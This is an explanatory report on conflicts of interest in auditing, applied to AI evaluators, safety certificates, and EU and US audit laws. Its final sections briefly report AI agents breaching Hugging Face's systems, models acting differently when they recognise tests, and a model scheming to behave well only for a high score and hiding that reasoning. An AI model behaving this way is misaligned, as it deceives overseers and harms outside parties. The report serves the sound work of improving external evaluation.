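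Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. The training covered skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Changing who pays auditors would not help those who can't recognise a fake payroll.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on the factory's record. The comparison therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays than the Gujarat experiment does. But nobody assigned the payers at random or reinspected the factories, so the study can't prove that the factories had violations the auditors didn't report.

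The two studies are more convincing together. The Gujarat study had independent measurements but changed several things at once, while the factory study separates the effect of payment from other influences but has only the auditors' own counts. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

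### The case for letting the company pay

Defenders of company-paid auditing can point out that auditors can't sell certificates nobody believes. Some evidence for this comes even from Gujarat's old market, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, though they doubt that it is enough without regulation.

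But an auditor can also build a reputation for leniency, and the company that chooses the auditor may prefer a lenient one. The hospital wants accuracy, but it doesn't choose the auditor and can't judge her accuracy until something goes wrong. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

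Accreditation is supposed to catch bad auditors sooner. Gujarat's board certified its auditors, recertified them every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. None of this stopped the false reports, apparently because hardly anyone repeated the measurements. An accreditation body that only reads a certification body's files may miss false reports for the same reason, and would learn more by redoing a few audits itself.

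The threat of a lawsuit isn't dependable either, since the courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability even after PIP's fraud had come to light.

The best argument for company-paid auditing is that somebody has to pay, and the company has the money and benefits from the certificate. A hospital with 50 suppliers could hardly fund 50 audits, especially if other hospitals would then read them for free. But this argument doesn't justify letting the company choose its auditor. In Gujarat, plants now pay for their audits but don't choose who does them.

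Letting a company choose its auditor has some practical value. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and describes auditors chosen by the company as more flexible than those appointed through public tenders. The company can also keep an auditor who already knows it, which is useful because a new auditor may need months to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such companies for longer than a year, which would keep most of this benefit.

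### Who pays the evaluators of AI?

According to Brundage and colleagues, the organisations that evaluate the most capable AI models rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers. Government bodies are an exception, and the largest the paper describes is the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues say it reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, though they caution that their figures are approximate.

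METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, said in one of its reports that it doesn't take payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products. NPR reports that METR nevertheless acknowledged an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", because it needs their unreleased models and would otherwise have to pay for a lot of computing power.

METR's disclosure shows why refusing money isn't enough. V in the earlier formula can be the value of access rather than profit. For an evaluator that exists to study unreleased models, the next model may be worth more than any fee, and only the developer can provide it. A certification body that loses the payroll company can look for another client, but an evaluator that loses access to one of the few leading developers has no real substitute. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may put evaluators under implicit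 pressure to avoid awkward findings.

Developers also decide how long evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit that schedule but then got only four days, NPR reports. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms.

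Commercial evaluators may have a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. It could lose that work if its evaluators embarrass Anthropic, though this doesn't show that they will be lenient. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

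Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest from past or future jobs. Evaluators need staff who understand advanced models, and many such people have worked for developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that they may still own shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. The risk is plausible, but Koivula and Tlaie give no example of an AI evaluator who softened a finding for these reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for moves in either direction between developers and evaluators. Waiting periods could make hiring harder because, by their estimate, only a few hundred people currently do this work full time.

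### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion by the top companies:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

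The fund would therefore raise about $50 million to $250 million a year from five such companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that each contribution would be in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. These are their own calculations from mid-2025, and they don't estimate what good assessments would cost.

The fund would break the direct link between a developer's payment and its assessor's next contract. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and have an independent non-profit run the fund. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If the developers jointly influence who qualifies as an assessor, they could keep out a strict one.

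The fund would change who chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat did, but the proposal doesn't include Gujarat's random back-checks or bonus for accuracy. Random assignment would also make less difference with so few evaluators, since only one or two may have the right expertise for a given test.

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, regulators, business customers in high-risk sectors and an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on it, so it has reason to want an accurate audit.

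But an insurer would have little reason to pay anyone to look for the risk of an AI catastrophe that its policy excludes. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI is harder to insure than cars because its risks are systemic and global, and that insurance would need strong liability laws to support it.

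Brundage and colleagues call for research on these models rather than recommending one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. This is reasonable, though the results from Gujarat offer some guidance on what to try first. A levy collected from developers would resemble the fixed cost that plants now pay, provided that someone other than the developer picks the evaluator and a second team repeats some of the tests.

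None of these payers could make a developer hand over an unreleased model, but a government with the legal power could. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the model evaluations that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. Their comparison of industries shows where governments already do more of the auditing, but it doesn't measure whether those audits work better. Public bodies might also need hundreds of staff, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that governments are slower than private firms to move resources.

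## What evidence do AI safety certificates and audit laws require?

A government can force an AI developer to hand over evidence, but much of the evidence customers see today comes from voluntary certificates. Many of these are for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI. Certification bodies audit companies against the standard in two stages and then check them every year, much as they do for information security.

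### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppose the payroll company adds an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about their pay. To earn the certificate, the company has to write policies for its use of AI, assess the risks, consider how the assistant might affect people, and decide which of the standard's controls to apply. The auditor checks whether the company does all this, but she doesn't have to ask the assistant any questions. If it tells a nurse that she is owed £200 when she isn't, that may reveal a weakness in the company's procedures, but the assistant can make mistakes even if the procedures are good.

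ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. NABCB reproduces an older rule that a certified company must not imply that its certificate covers a product. A developer may therefore advertise that it has a certified system for managing AI, but shouldn't call its model certified.

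The company proposes what the certificate will cover. It also determines whether it provides, produces or merely uses the AI, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), a guide from the audit firm Schellman. A developer might propose a scope that includes the products it sells but leaves out the models that only its own staff use. The certification body can't object to the omission unless it learns that those models exist.

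A company can also record exclusions in a second document, the statement of applicability, where it lists the standard's controls and justifies leaving any out. The certificate has to give the version number of this statement but not its contents, so a customer who wants to know what the auditor examined needs both documents.

### Looking up Anthropic's certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, runs a public registry of companies' security credentials. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes one credential, an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025. The listing describes the standard in one sentence but doesn't give the certificate's scope, issuer or any exclusions, so a customer who reads only the listing can't tell what the certificate covers.

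Anthropic makes the certificate available through its Trust Center, a website for its compliance documents. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. This suggests what the certificate covers, but Anthropic could group products on a help page in whatever way is convenient, so the page doesn't establish whether the auditors examined, say, how Anthropic trains unreleased models.

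A customer can check some of this without relying on Anthropic. Certification bodies must normally confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, though they may limit the answer in exceptional cases, such as for security. Asking the issuer is more reliable than trusting a PDF from the audited company, just as an auditor confirms a company's balance directly with its bank. But the customer needs to know who issued the certificate, and the registry doesn't list the issuer.

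### Who does the audit, and for how long?

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing experience, which can be as little as ten days. Every auditor must understand AI in general, but a team can divide the more technical knowledge among its members. Team leaders need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although until 2027 three information security audits can count instead.

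This seems enough for checking whether a company follows its risk procedures, but it is little preparation for judging whether a developer's tests would reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A certification body can bring in individual experts for that, but ISO/IEC 42006 bars it from outsourcing the work to another organisation, such as the specialist evaluator METR.

Certification bodies must also carry liability insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover, so certifying a leading AI developer could require a lot of it. The insurance covers damage that results when a certification body misses breaches of the standard, which ISO/IEC 42006 distinguishes from product liability. This gives certification bodies a reason to check a developer's procedures carefully, but probably a weaker reason to check the model.

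The audits are short. Tamura expects stage 1 to take one or two days and stage 2 three to nine days or more, so the initial audit might last 4 to 11 days. In both stages, auditors read documents and meet staff. By comparison, the voluntary standard for AI evaluators mentioned earlier recommends at least 20 business days for many independent evaluations.

Tamura gives a range of two to five days or more for the yearly surveillance audits, depending on how many people are in scope. Headcount helps an auditor estimate how many interviews are needed, but it is a poor measure of risk at an AI developer, where a small team can train a model that millions of people use. Basing audit length on headcount also means that a company may get a shorter audit by proposing a narrow scope.

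### Questionnaires and attacks on the product

Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is self-attestation, in which a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate and the Level 2 listing are based on the same audit, so the listing adds little to the certificate, although a company that displays both may seem to have passed two outside examinations.

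The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes instructions for auditors. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers organisations that use another organisation's AI, as the hospital would if its staff used the payroll assistant. To assess the defences against malicious inputs, an auditor checks that the organisation regularly attacks its own system and acts on what it finds. She reads reports of those attacks but doesn't have to attempt one.

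Some of the other instructions require her to examine the work more directly. For software development, she asks for samples such as configuration scripts and records of code changes. She also confirms that the customer does not rely solely on its supplier's audits. By this standard, the payroll company's certificate wouldn't excuse the hospital from checking how its own staff use the assistant.

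AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund), puts more weight on testing. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for agents. An accredited auditor reviews the controls of the company seeking certification, and outside testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or do something harmful. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months.

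If testers successfully attack the payroll assistant, they have evidence not written by the payroll company. But the company gives the testers access, and it might let them test a version with stricter safeguards than the one its customers use. The testers could reduce this risk by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of the attacks there. Even then, they would learn much more about the assistant than about how the developer of the underlying model handles that model's most dangerous capabilities.

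### What the EU can demand

Unlike certificates, laws may let someone demand evidence the company would rather keep private. The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

For most high-risk uses, the company that provides the system checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration that they comply. The Act calls this "internal control". The payroll company could sell software that ranks job applicants without any outsider examining it first. Regulators could later demand the documents and the data used for training and testing, and the source code if the other evidence wasn't enough.

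Biometric systems, such as some kinds of facial recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, the same type of organisation that assessed PIP's breast implants. The provider can choose to do its own assessment, called internal control, only if it has fully applied the EU's approved standards or specifications. AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product.

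A notified body that assesses a biometric system gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the system. If the company's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. These rules improve on those that applied to PIP's auditors. But the notified body runs its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the company's, so, as in the PIP case, a well-hidden fault may never prompt a test.

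None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act have been in force since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's required documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

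Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model in two situations. The first is to check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if the Commission finds that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A well-hidden fault may therefore escape a test here too. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In that case, the Commission doesn't need to find a gap in the developer's paperwork first.

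Of these laws' provisions, Article 92 comes closest to a right to test a model without the developer's consent, and only the Commission holds that right. A hospital that doubts a developer's safety report can complain, but it can't send its own expert to test the model.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

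New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the two states' duties as largely the same, including frameworks, transparency and reporting. Both states require developers to produce evidence but don't require them to hire an outsider to check it.

A published framework is still useful, because an employee can point to a specific promise the developer has broken. But unlike whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, employees who come forward under SB 53 don't get a share of the fine.

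California has also begun to decide who counts as a qualified AI auditor. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that under the bill, the state would set qualifications and standards for "independent verification organizations". The state could then designate auditors that have shown the necessary expertise.

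A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill defines an audit as either a check of whether an AI system complies with state law or an assessment of the system against an "advanced safety standard". Depending on the standard, that assessment could examine a model's behaviour as well as a company's paperwork. A register of good auditors is of limited use unless developers have to hire an auditor.

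A 2025 draft of AB 1405, published by LegiPlex, would have had AI auditors enrol with the state, but it covered only audits that another state law required. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so enrolment by itself wouldn't have given auditors anything to audit from the developers SB 53 covers.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York had not required such audits. The governor of Illinois signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), gives these dates and notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

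Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that much of the rest of the Illinois law closely follows the other two states' laws. The audit rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first meeting these conditions, whichever is later. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins in 2028, but the ban on false statements has no such delay.

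The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. If a developer's public report gives the result of a biological weapons test but redacts the method, the auditor can read the method, compare the date of the test with the model's release date, and ask any outside evaluator named in the report what it did.

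An auditor may find it harder to test the model, because the Act grants access to materials but doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff. She could argue that she can't check compliance without doing both, and a cooperative developer might agree. The European Commission doesn't need to make that argument, because Article 92 explicitly covers access to the model.

The Act also requires an assessment of whether the developer complied with its duties, including its duty to follow its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally. But the developer decides how specific to be, and a lax framework is easier to follow than a strict one, as with the payroll company's policy on leavers' accounts.

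The Act requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The developer can still weaken a promise it expects to break, but its customers and competitors will be able to see the change.

### The auditor's notebook

Under the Act, a developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict her from taking notes or from copying or removing documents. The Act allows this to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Some caution is sensible, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. An audit under the Act may therefore involve more travel than many ISO audits and leave the auditor with less evidence to take away.

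People may later doubt an auditor's work, as happened in the Delve case, and a reviewer can't learn much about the audit if the auditor wasn't allowed to make working papers. A better compromise would be to let her keep full notes on a secure computer at the developer's office, where a second auditor could read them.

The final report must describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

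State officials receive the redacted copy too, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still black out the same kinds of information. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit rules don't explain how.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These protections are worthwhile, but an auditor who writes an unfavorable report can still lose next year's contract, as in Gujarat's old system. The Act doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or require anyone to repeat part of the audit. It also doesn't define "financial interest", which leaves some doubt about whether a consulting firm that sells a developer's products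 could audit that developer.

Employees and the public provide some evidence the developer didn't choose. Staff who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the state, and the developer isn't allowed to retaliate. Anyone can report a critical safety incident. The Act doesn't require the auditor to review these reports, though an auditor who asked about them would probably learn more than from another policy document.

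### The White House Accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026, also promised outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

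The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended. As under Illinois law, the company has considerable say in what "intended" means. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they will help decide what a good audit is.

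The IANS news agency report *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as promising to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to the board's committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing the results, so a customer would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. In the meantime, a false public claim about an audit could still break another law. For example, California could seek a fine if a developer covered by SB 53 falsely announced that an auditor had approved its defences against catastrophic misuse.

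### What a false statement costs

The maximum fines differ enormously. In Illinois, a developer faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. In the EU, a general-purpose developer that gives the Commission misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be

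0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

or about 11 days' revenue. The company earns Illinois's $1 million in about 26 minutes.

As with defence contractors, lying is cheaper when the chance of getting caught, p, times the cost of getting caught, L, is less than the cost of honesty. Suppose that admitting a failed safety test would delay a model and cost its developer $5 million. If L is $1 million, lying is cheaper even if an audit is certain to expose it, unless the developer also fears losing customers or facing further lawsuits. If L is $600 million, a 1% chance of getting caught makes honesty cheaper, though regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty.

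Illinois directs its fines at developers. The Act sets none for an auditor who signs a careless report.

| Instrument | Who supplies the evidence | Who may test it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mostly the audited company | Certification body, mainly through documents and interviews | Possible loss of the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Company, plus the results of outside tests | Accredited auditor and outside testers | Possible loss of the certificate |
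| STAR for AI | Company | Nobody outside at Level 1; certification body at Level 2 | Possible loss of the listing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Company | Company for most uses; notified body for some; regulators afterwards | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading a regulator or notified body |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Developer, including anything the Commission demands | Commission, or experts it appoints | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
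| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | No outside test required | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | No outside test required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Developer, including unredacted documents | Independent auditor that the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company | External auditor or evaluator | None in the accord |

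## What can outsiders establish about an AI developer from a distance?

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and most people will never have the European Commission's power to demand a developer's documents. They can still read what the developer publishes and see how its models respond to requests. A developer may also agree to share some confidential documents with an evaluator.

### Grading companies on safety

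The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on each company up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about from A to F, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

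Much of the evidence came from the companies. The institute read their technical reports, policies and blog posts, and sent them a 35-question survey. It also used some outside evidence, such as news reports and results from safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) run by Stanford and others. But it admits it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

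Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Not answering directly lowers a company's grade a little, because one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain is whether it answered. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted all ten equally, that indicator would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade. The indirect effect may be larger, because the survey asks about things companies seldom publish. For example, it has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, and without answers a reviewer can't tell whether a company has no policy or a private one.

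The reviewers had no fixed rule for scoring missing evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, yet the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- in that domain and DeepSeek an F. They may have had good reasons, since they also saw evidence about each company's other practices. Overall, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, although only Z.ai answered the survey. That 0.01 gap means very little, since raising one domain from D to D+ would add 0.05 to a company's overall score.

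Comparing editions is also difficult because the respondents change. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the previous survey, the same number as this year. But xAI has since stopped answering, so at least one of this year's five must be new. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, perhaps because it became less careful, or perhaps because the reviewers had less to read about it.

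The institute kept 35 of its indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. It also asked for more detail about companies' financial ties to their outside evaluators, so a company could lose marks this year for ties it already had last year.

### Grading companies on disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. A developer gets a point for disclosing enough about, for example, the computing power it used to train a model, and no point if it discloses nothing. This is fair because the index measures transparency.

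The score is less informative about how a company behaves. For example, one indicator gives a developer a point for disclosing its measures against theft of the model, so a developer that describes weak measures can score higher on it than a competitor that keeps stronger ones secret.

Seven of the 13 developers wrote reports for the index. The researchers gathered the evidence on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Any of those six may have missed a point because the researchers overlooked a document, though the researchers gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

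Developers that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be because more open companies are more willing to write one, but a report also lets a company publish new information. In the 2024 edition, companies did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise in scores.

| Edition | Source of the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers searched public information | 37 |
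| 2024 | Companies wrote reports, which could include new information | 58 |
| 2025 | Companies wrote seven reports and researchers gathered evidence on six other companies; new indicators | 41 |

The average scores rose in 2024 and then fell, partly because the industry became more open and then less so. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, even though both companies wrote their own reports in both years. But the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed exactly the same things could have lost points.

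The index also covered different companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 for the four companies it scored for the first time, a total of 86. The average for the other nine was

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

so the newcomers lowered the 2025 average by about eight points.

Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. This does not necessarily mean that cooperation collapsed, because the researchers approached a larger group in 2025. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the number writing reports fell only from nine to seven.

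### Testing a model through an interface

If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with a crime, an outsider can check by asking the model for help. Developers commonly let customers' software send requests to a model through an API, or application programming interface. A tester can use the API to send thousands of requests and record the answers, without relying on the company's report of what the model does.

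A single harmful answer disproves the claim that a model always refuses harmful requests, but a refusal is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. If a tester sends 300 randomly chosen requests and the model refuses them all, she can be fairly confident that it complies with fewer than about 1% of requests of that kind. But criminals don't choose their wording at random, and they can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no tester can efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques she tries.

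What outsiders can establish also depends on the developer, which decides what they can test. Before release, testers have to accept whichever version of the model the developer supplies. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers giving them more time by letting them start on an earlier, similar version. It is difficult to decide how similar that version must be. Models also change after release, and UK AISI has suggested testing them again after significant updates, such as a connection to web search.

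Test results also depend on safeguards, such as the separate filters many developers use to block dangerous requests and answers. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while testing with them off shows more about what it could do for someone who bypasses them. A developer that reports only results with the filters on may make its model look safer than it will be once someone gets around them.

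Short testing periods also limit what outsiders can establish. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. In so little time, testers can run their existing tools but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. If the model fails to complete a dangerous task, they may not have time to find out whether it lacks the ability or their own software broke.

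The developer may also withhold useful technical detail. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then choosing one. Suppose the model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 attempts. If the interface also shows log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of those probabilities, she might see a value of −4.6 for that word and calculate

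e^(−4.6) ≈ 0.01

from a single request. Longer answers are harder, because the model could express the same dangerous idea in many different ways.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that records them could train its next model on them, and a high score would then be poor evidence of ability. For this reason, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides' information needs protection. Published scores raise the same concern, because Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A tester who wants to check a score should repeat the original questions and then add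 some the developer has never seen.

### Reading confidential documents off site

An evaluator can learn more if the developer lets her read its internal test reports. The developer can share them remotely, on a server that records who opens them and ends her access on an agreed date.

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, that describe how much a developer lets an evaluator see. Each level includes everything in the level below it. Access Levels differ from AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit gives.

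| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, test versions from during training, switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, list and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities, and whether its safeguards have obvious weaknesses |
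| AL2 | Retrain the model on her own data, see log-probabilities | Details of how the developer ran its tests | Whether simple requests fail to bring out dangerous abilities, and whether the developer's methods were sound |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | Whether reported results match the transcripts, and whether the model has hidden behaviour that its answers don't reveal |

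At all three levels, the evaluator gets at least 20 business days, so a test that lasts less than a week doesn't meet even AL1. When Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, no developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 days. As far as they knew, outside evaluators also hadn't tried full access to the internals of a closed model, one whose developer doesn't release it for others to run.

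Retraining helps an evaluator find out whether a model can do something it refuses to do. Suppose the model won't explain a dangerous procedure, but does so after she retrains it on ordinary examples of helpful answers. It could probably have explained the procedure before the retraining. If her examples contain the procedure, though, she may have taught it to the model.

At AL1, an auditor learns much of what she knows about a developer's internal tests from the developer's own statements. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This self-attestation was specific enough that an employee could have exposed it if it were false, but METR couldn't confirm it without seeing the results.

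Even genuine transcripts can mislead if the developer selects them. Suppose a model fails a safety test half the time, and the developer runs the test five times. The chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

so the developer will almost certainly have a passing transcript to send. If the evaluator can run the same test on the same version five times, the chance that it passes every time is only about 3%. The documents are therefore much more useful to an evaluator who can also use the model. Charnock and colleagues agree that one kind of access can't simply replace another.

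### What tests of the final model miss

Even an evaluator with AL3 access may arrive too late if she examines only the version the developer is about to release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else does. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release is probably necessary but not enough to ensure safety. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, goes further: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

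In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is hard to dispute, since a test just before release can't prevent something that has already happened. But outsiders who tested the model earlier might not have seen the breach coming.

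Tests of the model also won't reveal gaps in how the developer supervises it. For example, the developer might monitor the agents that write its code but forget the ones that run its experiments.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes in its reasoning that it will behave well only to get a high score. The developer notices and trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. The final model never writes anything of the kind, either because the training removed the goal or because it only stopped the model from writing about it.

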